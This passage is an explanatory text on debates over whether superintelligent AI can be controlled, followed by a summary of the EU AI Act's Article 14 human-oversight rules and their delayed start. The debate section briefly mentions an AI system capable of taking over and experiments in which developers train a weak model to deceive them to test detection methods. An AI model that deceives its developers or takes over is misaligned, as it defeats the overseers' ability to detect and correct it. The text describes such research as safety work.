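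That pessimism about time later led Yudkowsky to support a halt. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. An unsolved problem is therefore a reason to do more research, and may also be a reason to wait for the results before building a superintelligence.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky in 2022. He agreed that people may get only one chance with the first AI system capable of taking over, but he argued that they can learn from experiments and failures before then. For example, developers can train a weak model to deceive them and see whether their methods detect it. If the methods fail, nobody gets hurt and the developers can try again. This weakens Yampolskiy's claim that there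 is no second chance but doesn't refute it, because a method that detects deception in a weak model may miss it in a stronger one.

Yampolskiy also wants more safety research. He compares his results to Gödel's theorem, which did not lead mathematicians to give up mathematics. He and Christiano disagree mostly about whether research can make superintelligence safe enough to build.

### Human oversight in European law

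The European Union has already written a standard of control into law. Article 14 of its AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the amount of oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people in charge must be able to:

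- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware that they may come to trust it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its decisions
- stop it safely.

For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, at least two competent people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 does not demand full control, and its warning about excessive trust reflects what Bainbridge and later psychologists found. But a developer can supply a stop button without ensuring that a tired supervisor will press it in time. The law also classifies systems mainly by their use, not their autonomy, so software that only ranks job applicants can be high-risk, while an agent that writes code unsupervised all week may not be.

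Article 14 does not apply yet. Its obligations for uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them nine days before that date. They will now start on 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws cover, such as lifts and toys. Until the obligations start, Europeans who want a person to review a computer's decision about them have to rely on other laws, such as the data protection rules that let them contest some fully automated decisions.
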